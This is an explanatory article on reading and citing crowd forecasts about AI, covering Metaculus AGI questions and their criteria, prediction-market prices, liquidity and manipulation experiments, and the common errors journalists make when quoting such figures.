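# How journalists, funders and officials cite crowd forecasts about AI

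## What crowd forecasts about AI are and how they reach print

A crowd forecast is a probability or date produced by combining many people's judgments or trades. Several websites publish such forecasts about artificial intelligence. Typical questions are when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) will arrive, whether the US will pass a law on AI safety, and which company will have the best model next summer. Journalists quote the forecasts, grantmakers use them when deciding what to fund, and governments cite them in reports.

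The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, about a decade ago. Its main AGI question opened in August 2020. Real-money prediction markets have since signed data deals with newsrooms. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists Dow Jones, CNN, CNBC and Fox among the partners.

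### Where the numbers come from

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, a site that collects and combines forecasts without trading. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability. Forecasters stake no money, but they compete for places on accuracy leaderboards and, in tournaments, for cash prizes. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* counts the AGI question among the site's most cited. The question asks, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed an answer of 8 November 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. It also showed an interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the probability, of March 2028 to October 2036.

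Manifold is a play-money market, where users buy and sell positions in a currency with no cash value. It hosts a copy of the same AGI question, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which settles by the same criteria. In spring 2026 the copy had 23 traders and an expected date in 2036.

On Polymarket and Kalshi the money is real. Polymarket has a contract that pays out if OpenAI announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. On 27 April 2026 it traded at 16%, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data. Kalshi's contracts cover any company. In mid-2026 they stood at 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 73% for one before 2031, as Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* records. The 73% looks bolder than the Metaculus date, which puts only about half the probability before the end of 2030. But the Kalshi contract pays on a company's explicit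 statement that it has achieved AGI, so a press release could settle it, whatever the system could do. (How much the wording of AGI questions matters is a subject of its own.)

Expert panels differ from all of these because researchers choose the members, put the same questions to everyone during a fixed period, and publish afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP, made up of AI experts and superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on earlier questions. Its eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and came out on 2 June. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, some twenty years after the Metaculus date. Part of that gap must come from the panel's strict definition, which requires the AI to outdo top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

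Readers can find out who was asked in a panel, which is an advantage, but a panel can still be wrong, and the mix of members matters a good deal. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. So "experts expect" can mean quite different things depending on which experts the researchers invited.

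### How many forecasts become one

The headline figure on Metaculus is the community median, which the site calls the Community Prediction. Metaculus leaves out forecasts from bots by default. It takes each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and calculates a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. The weight of the *n*th forecast is proportional to e^√*n*, so on a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √*N* of them have to forecast or update before the figure shifts much. For 1,900 forecasters, that is about 44 people.

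The site's worked example has three forecasters and ignores the weights. On the first day, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community figure is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%, which lowers the median to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and the figure falls to 50%, although Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts and neither of them thinks the probability is 50%. Such jumps are usually negligible with hundreds of forecasters but not with a dozen, so a forecast should appear with the number of forecasters.

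The 1,900 forecasters on the AGI question may well include people who last looked at it long ago. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster reaffirms it. The AGI question is scheduled to run from 2020 to the end of 2199, so by default a forecast could stand for almost 18 years. Old forecasts have less weight in the median, but the count doesn't show how many people have updated recently.

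For a date question, each forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over possible dates. The site combines the curves, and the community median is the date with half of the combined probability before it. The other half can extend far into the future. In 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 and put 1.4% of the probability after 2199. The median would be the same whether those late dates fell in 2060 or 2260. Manifold's "expected" date is an average weighted by probability, so later dates make it later. Some of the gap between Manifold's 2036 and the Metaculus date may therefore come from the arithmetic alone.

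### How a price becomes a percentage

A prediction market sells contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 62 cents is read as a 62% chance, which is how Ibrahim and Zaki convert prices in their study. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to get back 70 cents for every 62 spent, so they buy, while someone who thinks it is 50% sells. The price settles where buying and selling balance.

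A prediction market's price gives more weight to traders who stake more money, whereas a median counts every forecaster equally. One trader with a large account can outweigh a hundred with small ones, which can make the price less reliable if the large trader is poorly informed.

The percentage Polymarket displays is normally the midpoint between the best bid (the most a buyer currently offers) and the best ask (the least a seller will accept), so it may not be a price anyone paid. If the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40, the site shows 37%, though a buyer would pay 40 cents. If the gap exceeds ten cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, however old it is. A reporter who copies "37%" without checking the bids and asks can't tell readers whether it is a midpoint or the last trade.

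Trading volume, the total money that has changed hands since a contract opened, is a market's rough counterpart to the number of forecasters. Liquidity is the money currently in open offers. According to Struct, the Polymarket contract on an OpenAI announcement had a volume of about $78,000 from 504 traders and liquidity of about $9,100 by mid-2026. These are small sums, and in a thin market a small trade can move the price.

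### The rules that settle a question

Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide its outcome. Metaculus describes them as "akin to a legal contract", a fair comparison because forecasters are predicting how the rules will apply, whatever the title suggests. If the rules are inadequate, a question can close without an answer. This happened to a Metaculus question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", because the text had never defined the term.

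The title of a question about AI law can differ greatly from the rules that decide it. Polymarket has a contract titled "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?". According to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, it pays if a federal law contains any one of several provisions, including a ban on using AI for a particular application, such as interacting with customers. A narrow consumer law about chatbots might qualify, though few readers would call that an AI safety bill. Kalshi lists very similar provisions under the title "Will AI regulation become law in 2026?", and Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* had that contract at 32% in March 2026. The Polymarket contract stood at 27% in late April. Under their rules, the two contracts cover nearly the same event, priced a month apart, but a reader who saw "32% for AI regulation" and "27% for an AI safety bill"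 would take them for different events, the second harder to achieve than the first.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a policy-focused forecasting platform, worded its version more carefully. It asked whether Congress would pass a law before January 2026 that "substantively regulates" AI, excluding acts that only fund research, set up study committees or define terms. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

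### From the question page to the headline

The OpenAI contract is a useful example because a well-known outlet reported on it. Its question page shows the event (an announcement by OpenAI or its official representative), the deadline (31 December 2026), the evidence that counts (official information from the company, along with a consensus of credible reporting), the bids and asks, the volume and the current price.

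In late 2025 The Information, a technology news site, wrote that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI "an 11% to 15% chance of announcing" AGI in the following year. The sentence is careful for this kind of reporting, since it names both markets and keeps the crucial word "announcing". But it omits the date of the prices and the gap between bid and ask. It also combines two contracts with separate rules into one range, without making clear which market was at which end.

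The article also omits the trading volume. It mentions that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million the week before, so a reader could easily suppose that people had bet similar sums on the AGI question. The total on Polymarket was at most $78,000, because that was the cumulative volume half a year later.

The next person to use the number will probably work from the article without opening the question page. A single loose paraphrase can change which event the forecast describes, for example by turning "a chance of announcing AGI" into "a chance of AGI".

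The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, an item in an AI newsletter, reported that Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best AI model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. The headline described Google as winning the "2026 AI race", which extended the forecast to the whole year and left out the about one-in-three chance that Google would not have the best model at the end of June.

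Deadlines are especially easy to lose. On 10 October 2026 Polymarket posted on X that a cryptocurrency bill, the Clarity Act, had a 5% chance of becoming law. The post gave no deadline or trading volume. The same day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026) repeated the figure as the chance that the bill "ever" gets signed, but a contract with an end date covers only the chance of signing by that date.

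Some forecasts pass through a collection before they reach print. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* gathers 123 forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold and cuts each to a short phrase with a percentage and a month. The page carries a warning that the forecasts have "limited precision". For example, in June 2026 it listed an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2039 and a 78% chance that it would arrive before 2040. No one could consistently give both figures for the same definition of AGI, because anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. The two figures most likely come from separate questions with separate participants, but the short phrases don't show this.

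Forecasts cited in grant memos and government reports can also go out of date, because people go on reading these documents for months or years. In the first half of 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI was February 2033. A memo giving that date would have been accurate when it was written, but by the second half of the year the median was November 2030, more than two years earlier, with the number of forecasters still at about 1,900. Ibrahim and Zaki make the same point about market odds in the press, where an article quotes the price at one moment and nobody corrects it if the market moves back. A citation protects later readers if it gives the source, the exact question, the date, and the number of forecasters or the volume of trade.

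### Who uses the numbers, and for what

Journalists mostly want a current figure from a named source that fits into a sentence. They can write "Polymarket traders put it at 16%" without picking an expert or defending their own view. A live market price suits them because it is always available and changes with the news. They have less space than funders or officials to explain where a figure came from, and usually a larger audience.

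A funder deciding whether to back a campaign for AI legislation needs to know how much its money would change the odds that a law will pass, and the odds alone are of limited help. Metaculus offers something close to this in its conditional pairs, in which forecasters answer the same question twice, first assuming that some other event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. But both events must already have questions on the site, and hardly any grant does. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the older alternatives as poor: a commissioned team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, while markets and Metaculus covered only a small sample of general-interest questions. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which should make custom forecasts cheap, but Alexander says it is still unclear whether they can handle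 conditional ones.

Officials need a forecast they can defend to a hostile reader who checks the footnote. The exact definition of the event matters more to them than the latest market price, because they may have to distinguish a law that regulates AI from one that only funds research into it. They also have reason to want a record of past results. The RAND Forecasting Initiative publishes the crowd's final forecast next to the outcome, so an official can cite both. However, a single 1% forecast for an event that didn't happen is very little evidence that the next forecast will be accurate.

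## Reading a quoted date for AGI

Many of the AGI dates in circulation come from one of two Metaculus questions. The older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020, and a UK government report has cited it. The other opened that August and is about the first "general AI system", without the "weakly". In late July 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. These dates are more than three years apart, and a writer could report either as "the Metaculus forecast for AGI".

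Neither question's title contains the term AGI. Early versions of the rules defined "an artificial general intelligence", but Metaculus later changed the phrase to "an AI system". A headline about these questions that mentions AGI uses a term that Metaculus has replaced.

### What each question requires

The weaker question is about a single system with four abilities, all of which a typical college graduate should have. The system must:

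- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
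- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited OpenAI's GPT-3 with the pronoun test, its GPT-4 with the SAT and its GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

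That count is generous. The rules call for one system that can do everything, although newer models can presumably do whatever GPT-3 could. The SAT requirement is now harder to meet in one respect, because a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. No official body judges the Turing test. The Loebner contest no longer runs, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed at 60% with 791 forecasters.

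*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, called the Turing test the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. If Mollick is right, AI passed it but had not yet passed the test that uses a 1984 video game. One reason may be that AI companies have little to gain from the game. A forecast for the weaker question therefore includes a guess about when someone will make the effort to run the test.

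The stronger question sets a higher bar, with tasks that only some humans need to be able to do. Its system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges deliberately try to unmask the machine;
- control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- average at least 90% on a question-and-answer test by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers dozens of subjects;
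- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

The system also has to be "unified". For example, it should be able to report its progress while it builds the car, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count. Manifold's copy of the rules lists three ways to settle the question: a demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. A company could settle this question with a statement, as with the Kalshi contract, but the statement would have to cover all four abilities.

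By late 2026 the two benchmark requirements look met. Leading models have averaged above 90% on the Hendrycks test since about 2024. On programming, Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, that the best models often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Such tasks are well beyond an interview problem, though a formal APPS score would be better evidence. The long Turing test and model car requirements still look unmet. In June 2026 AI Digest listed an 81% chance that a robot would make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen (the "coffee test") by the end of 2028, so forecasters evidently thought robots couldn't do it yet.

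The rules also seem to have changed. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject of the Hendrycks test as well as the 90% average. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, requires only the average. The difference could matter, because a faulty answer key in one subject might have disqualified a system that was otherwise good enough. If Metaculus dropped the 75% minimum, forecasts from before and after the change are about slightly different events.

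### How the medians have moved

The earliest medians below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article from about 2023. Its headline is misleading because the date was the median for the weaker question, on "weakly general" AI. The crowd therefore gave even odds that such AI would arrive after January 2026. The question was still open when that month ended.

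| When read | Median, weaker question | Median, stronger question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
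| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The median forecast for the weaker definition of AGI moved 24 years earlier between 2020 and about 2023, then drifted later. It was two years away in December 2024 and still two years away in June 2026. The median for the stronger definition moved more than three years later during 2025, then returned most of the way by July 2026.

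In July, the interquartile range was 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for the weaker question and 26 March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger one. By December 2026, anyone quoting the weaker question's range is including an early end that has already passed.

### What "AGI in 2030" leaves out

In February 2025 the stronger question had a median of 4 April 2030 and an interquartile range of October 2026 to April 2038. A hurried writer might turn that into this sentence:

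> Forecasters expect AGI in 2030.

A true sentence takes more words:

In February 2025, about 1,500 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds that someone would announce a "general AI system" by early April 2030, and a one-in-four chance that the announcement would come after mid-April 2038. To count, the system had to be able to pass a set of tests that included robotics.

The word "expect" is the most misleading part of the short version. Half of the probability lay after early April 2030. A quarter fell between October 2026 and April 2030, or roughly 7% a year, and the next quarter was spread over eight years, or about 3% a year. These figures imply only about a 4% chance that the system would arrive during 2030.

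Leaving out the range also makes the forecast hard to judge later. If the system arrives in 2037, people who remember the short version will say that forecasters were wrong by seven years, although 2037 was inside the middle half of the forecast. The short version also omits who the forecasters were, what they meant by AGI and when they were asked. The date of the forecast matters because the median changed within months, and by October 2025 it was June 2033.

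Adding the range helps only if the writer reads it correctly. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* took a 25th percentile of 2027 to mean that "one in four forecasters" thought AGI was less than eighteen months away. The percentile is the date by which the combined forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving, and it doesn't measure how many forecasters expect AGI by then. If all 1,900 forecasters had submitted the same forecast, with a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, the 25th percentile would be the same, but none of them would think AGI likely by then.

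### Median, mode and mean

Forecasts for AGI tend to be lopsided, because the date can't be earlier than today but could be many decades away. In the July 2026 forecast for the stronger question, the 25% of probability just before the median covered about two and a half years, and the 25% just after it covered about six. In a forecast like this, the mode (the most likely year) comes before the median, and the mean (the average Manifold displays) comes after it.

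AI Digest's list from June 2026 can illustrate the arithmetic, though its figures come from separate questions. The list showed a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030, 72% before 2035 and 84% before 2046.

- **Mode:** probably 2027. The 18 months to the end of 2027 hold 32% of the probability, while the following two years hold only 23%.
- **Median:** about the middle of 2029, if the probability for 2028 and 2029 is spread evenly.
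- **Mean:** about 2035 if the remaining 16% falls in 2060 on average, but about 2042 if it falls in 2100 on average.

So someone with exactly these beliefs could answer "2027", "2029" or "2035" when a journalist asked for a date. The mean is the least useful of the three to quote, because it depends heavily on dates nobody knows much about. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which an AI passes a demanding Turing test, displayed a mean of 2046 in spring 2026. Readers can't tell from that figure the date by which the traders thought success was as likely as not.

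The best-known example of confusing the mode with the median involves *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes humans in 2027, and many readers took the title to be the authors' median. The authors have since clarified that 2027 was their most likely year when they published and that their medians were later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts Lifland's median at around 2031 at the time of one of his posts.

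The most likely year is a reasonable choice for a scenario, which has to follow one course of events, but comparing it with a median is misleading. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* wrote that *AI 2027* had "quietly nudged" its median from 2027 to about 2030, and called this a three-year slip. But 2027 was never the median, so at least part of the slip comes from comparing two different statistics.

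### What a falling median shows

By late July 2026 the stronger median was 27 months earlier than it had been in June, and the weaker one almost ten months earlier. News about AI is the obvious explanation. Wiblin describes a gloomy mood in October 2025, which lifted in December when programmers found that AI agents could handle sizeable projects alone. Rapid revenue growth and a new mathematical result followed in 2026. Wiblin brought his own dates forward by about a year over this period and thought that was typical of people who follow AI closely.

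The timing fits this explanation only loosely. In October 2025, the median for the stronger definition of AGI was June 2033. By June 2026, half a year after the agents had impressed so many programmers, it had moved only four months earlier. It then moved earlier by more than two years, compared with Wiblin's one. Either the Metaculus crowd reacted late or something besides the news moved the median.

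A change in who was forecasting may explain the shift. The number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900 from June to July, but Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight. A few dozen people who arrive or return after a striking piece of news can therefore move the median a long way, even if nobody else updates their forecast.

The same could have happened in the other direction in 2025. Between February and August, the number of forecasters on the stronger question rose by 242, from 1,499 to 1,741, the count Metaculus showed when the median was July 2032. The newest 242 forecasts would have carried about 95% of the weight. Some of those must have been updates by existing forecasters, but newcomers with later dates could still have caused much of the two-year shift without anyone changing their mind.

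The criteria for resolving a question also affect how to read its date. If an AI passes an exam ten years early, either AI is ahead of schedule or the exam was easier than people thought, and the median falls in both cases. This ambiguity was present when medians fell from 2020 to 2023. At one point in 2022, the median for the weaker question dropped six years, from 2042 to 2036, and observers attributed the drop to a handful of new research papers. Those papers were news, but the weaker question relies on written tests, which language models turned out to be good at long before they could do most jobs. A median can also fall when nothing about AI has changed, because forecasters come to expect a lenient ruling, for example that a short Turing test will count.

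Comparing the two questions is one check, because important news about AI should move both forecasts, while a change in one question's rules should have little effect on the other. Both forecasts fell in the summer of 2026, which is evidence for news, or at least for a shift in mood that the two crowds shared.

A median that moves later needs similar care, because it can do so just because time passes without the event. In December 2024, forecasters on the weaker question gave the event a 25% chance of happening before 10 September 2025. Once that date had passed without the event, they had to spread that 25% over later dates. If they kept the rest of the curve the same shape, the new median would be the date by which they had previously given the event a 62.5% chance, around late 2027 or early 2028. The actual median in October 2025 was 17 October 2027. The median could therefore have moved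 ten months later since December 2024 without any bad news about AI.

The stronger median can't have moved so much later in 2025 for this reason alone, since little of its probability lay in the months that had passed. More likely it followed the mood that Wiblin describes. Yet Wiblin also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks and shows AI progressing two to three times faster from September 2024 than before. Todd scored forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

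That is a reason to cite the development that supposedly caused a move in the median, rather than the move itself, as evidence about AI. It doesn't prove the crowd wrong about AGI. Epoch AI points out that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still give late dates because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI.

### Would a system that met the criteria be AGI?

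Most readers probably take AGI to mean an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a reasonable definition and criticizes businesses for using much lower bars. A loosely quoted date could hurt two groups the paper describes, students who avoid certain fields because they think AGI is about to make those fields pointless and chief executives who choose investments on the same assumption.

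By this standard, the weaker question is not about AGI. If Mollick's count is right, the models of early 2026 had only an Atari game left to finish before they counted as "weakly general" AI, and finishing it would not have made them able to do every intellectual task. Anyone citing a date from this question should keep the word "weakly" and preferably mention the kind of tests involved.

The stronger question is harder to judge because its rules leave out a lot of what people do at work. None of the four requirements involves learning a new job or managing a project for months, and a single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car. Wiblin's main reason for caution in 2026 was that AI remained poor at messy tasks such as running a shop, even as it became excellent at well-specified ones. A system could in principle meet all four requirements and still have that weakness.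 Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the system meeting the requirements will fall short of AGI at 76%, but the market had only seven traders and its creator decides the outcome, so the figure is little more than a few people's opinion.

The stronger question's bar may also be too high. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, thought its criteria described a weak form of superintelligence, and he regarded GPT-4 as already a kind of AGI, though a slow and forgetful one. Few humans could score 90% across dozens of academic subjects and also pass the programming test. Because the question also requires a robot, an AI that could do every desk job would not settle it until that AI, or something like it, had built the car. The stronger question could therefore give too late a date for a reader who is worried about office work.

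A machine can pass the Turing test without being able to do the judges' jobs, and a very capable machine can fail it by typing too fast or knowing too much. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by the Cambridge research centre CHIA of an article in *Science*, says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, although it still influences how people talk about AGI. Both Metaculus questions date from 2020 and still depend on the test.

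The broader definition would have made the Metaculus question difficult to settle. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the stronger Metaculus question with Manifold markets that define AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can. It finds the Manifold wording more subjective but closer to what AGI means than Metaculus's tests are.

It is also unclear how closely forecasters follow the tests. On a companion Metaculus question about the share of Americans who will have jobs five years after AGI, the median in July 2026 was 39.7%, compared with about 60% today, though only 28 people had answered. An AI that could only pass exams and assemble a model car would hardly put a third of workers out of their jobs, so at least some of these forecasters seem to have had something much more capable in mind. If forecasters on the main question do the same, its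 median mixes, in unknown proportions, forecasts of when an AI will pass the tests with forecasts of when AGI as ordinary readers understand it will arrive.

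## Judging whether a market price is good evidence

Unlike the Metaculus dates for AGI, odds on AI companies, products and laws come mainly from prediction markets. These markets display a percentage just as prominently whether people have traded a few hundred dollars or several million. To judge how reliable a price is, a reader can check five things: the money at stake and the depth of the order book, the number of traders, whether they use real money, how long the contract has to run, and whether a winner could ever collect.

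### Money at stake and the order book

The trading volume at the top of a market's page can mislead because it may cover several contracts. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* divides the possible values of the AI company Anthropic at its stock market debut into ranges, each traded as a separate contract. On 4 November 2026, the leading range, $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, stood at 66%, and the total volume was $319,365. Only $67,976 of that was traded in the leading range, so a writer who cited the total as support for the 66% would overstate the money behind it almost five times.

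A YES share in the leading range cost 68.3 cents and a NO share cost 37.3 cents. Buying NO at 37.3 cents amounts to selling YES at 62.7 cents, so the prices implied a probability between 63% and 68%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The range from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion was listed at 7%, but the lowest asking price for a YES share was 11.1 cents and the highest bid was 3.2 cents, so anything from 3% to 11% would have been a fair reading.

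The size of the offers matters as much as their price. An order book lists how many shares each person is offering to trade and at what price, so anyone can estimate what it would cost to raise the price five points at that moment by adding up the offers between the current price and one five points higher. Ibrahim and Zaki have estimated this cost across Polymarket from past trades. All the open offers on the contract about OpenAI announcing AGI totaled about $9,100.

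Volume is a weaker guide than depth because it counts the same money every time it changes hands. Two people who trade the same $100 fifty times create $5,000 of volume. Some people also trade for reasons unrelated to the question. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Polymarket had exceeded $2 billion in weekly volume for eight weeks running, but that industry observers couldn't tell how much of it came from users hoping to qualify for a giveaway of the company's planned digital token.

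A deep order book now doesn't guarantee that the price was reliable a few hours ago. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that a market can be well calibrated on average, meaning that events it prices at 40% happen about 40% of the time, and still spend hours or days at a price produced by a burst of one-sided trading. The previous week's price chart is therefore worth checking before quoting today's figure.

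### The number of traders and the kind of money

The number of traders shows whether a price could come from just two people disagreeing, but it is a weaker guide to how many opinions the price reflects. In *Electoral Predictions on Polymarket*, which covers 959 election-related events, the top 1% of traders accounted for 73.7% of the volume. If trading in the OpenAI contract was equally lopsided, five of its 504 traders accounted for nearly three quarters of the volume.

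The evidence for dismissing a price because traders use play money is weak. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reviews the record of Manifold, a play-money platform. Its markets were well calibrated as of November 2023, it predicted the 2022 US midterm elections more accurately than several real-money markets, and it was only slightly less accurate than Metaculus. The paper also cites earlier research which concluded that a motivated and knowledgeable group of traders matters more than the use of real money.

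Manifold's currency did have some value, because users could convert it into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. In April 2024, the company announced that it would cut the currency's donation value to a tenth. Over the next week, the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold, so users evidently cared about what the currency could buy.

Manifold began in 2021, so its good record as of November 2023 couldn't include any question that had taken more than about two years to settle. The record is therefore hardly any evidence about play-money prices for AGI in 2036, though it is evidence about play-money prices for next month's model release.

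### Moving 817 prices on purpose

Rasooly and Rozzi also ran the largest field experiment on whether outsiders can make a lasting change to a prediction market's price. From December 2023 to April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, to three groups. In the first group they bought YES shares until the price rose five percentage points. In the second they bought NO shares until it fell five points, and they left the third alone. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

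The trades opened a gap of ten points between the average prices of the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so other traders had not fully corrected the prices. Moving each market cost at most $2, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move.

Their model gives two reasons why a price doesn't simply return to its earlier level after a push. First, traders have limited money and dislike risk, so even those who are sure that a price is wrong will bet only so much against it. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, only about 40% of a push from 50% to 55% wore off. Second, traders treat the price as information. Someone who thought 50% was right sees 55%, wonders what others know, and revises upwards. The more traders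 learn from the price, the longer the push lasts.

Some markets resisted better than others. The table gives the share of the push that had worn off after a week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% |
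| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the difference for total volume is the weakest of the five. Whether anyone has traded since yesterday therefore appears to be a better check than total volume, the figure that market pages display most prominently. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, only 37% of the push had disappeared after a week.

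The result for Metaculus makes sense, since traders who can look up an outside estimate have less need to learn from the price. But the price in such a market then partly repeats the Metaculus forecast. A writer who cites Manifold's copy of the AGI question alongside the original shouldn't count them as two independent sources.

Using real money did not clearly help prices recover from manipulation. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, pushing prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72 per push. Prices in the group they had pushed up stayed above those in the group they had pushed down on all six days with full data. Among markets with trading in the previous day, 43% of the push wore off, compared with 51% in the play-money experiment, but the real-money sample is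 too small to show that the two rates really differ.

These findings contradict a 2004 review in which the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts to manipulate prices had little effect beyond a short transition. In an experiment with racetrack betting, the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes. That result may not apply to AI markets, because horse races settle the same day and bettors probably agree more closely on the odds than traders do on AI.

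The experiment covered only small markets. Nobody has randomly pushed the price of a contract with millions of dollars behind it, so it would be a mistake to apply the 60-day figure to one. For questions about AGI, the figure probably understates the effect of manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would settle after 2025 because such markets are less typical of other platforms, but they acknowledge that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

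### The cost of waiting

A price can also be wrong when nobody is manipulating it and almost every trader knows the right probability. Suppose that all but one of the traders give an event four years away a 3% chance, and that their money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A NO share has a 97% chance of paying a dollar in four years, so it is worth 0.97/1.04⁴ today, or about 83 cents. Now an enthusiast pays 17 cents for a YES share, which puts the price of NO at 83 cents. The other traders think 17% is far too high, but buying NO to correct it would earn them no more than they could earn elsewhere.

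The 17% is only an upper limit on the price. To the same traders, a YES share is worth 0.03/1.04⁴, or about 2.6 cents, and they would buy any offered for less. Between 2.6 and 17 cents, they have no reason to buy YES or NO, so the price can be anywhere in that range. Because the gap is wider than ten cents, Polymarket would display the price of the last trade, which may well be the enthusiast's.

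The range of possible prices is about 14.5 points wide whatever the traders believe. If they all thought the chance was 50%, the price could be anywhere from 43% to 57%, which would still give a reader roughly the right idea. If they all thought it was 3%, a range that wide could make the event look more than five times as likely as they believe. Waiting therefore makes long-dated prices most misleading for events that are unlikely or nearly certain.

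The standard example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, note that NO traded at around 96 cents for months. Taken literally, that price implies a 4% chance that he would return. However, a trader who bought NO at 96 cents would earn about 4.2% for locking up the money for most of a year, much the same as from a safe investment.

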